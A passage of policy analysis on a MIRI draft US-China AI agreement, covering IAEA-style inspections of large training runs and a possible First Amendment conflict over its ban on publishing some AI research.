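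An agreement doesn't need an independent regulator. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear sites in China alongside Chinese agencies that answer to the government. The MIRI draft would likewise put American and Chinese inspectors at the sites of larger training runs and place auditors inside high-risk organizations. These arrangements could catch a company or province that was deceiving Beijing. An independent regulator would be little help if Beijing itself ordered the cheating.

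The draft's ban on publishing and teaching some kinds of AI research could also conflict with the US First Amendment's protection of speech. Scher and colleagues cite American law on nuclear secrets as a precedent but acknowledge that the courts have never settled whether its restrictions on private researchers are constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.
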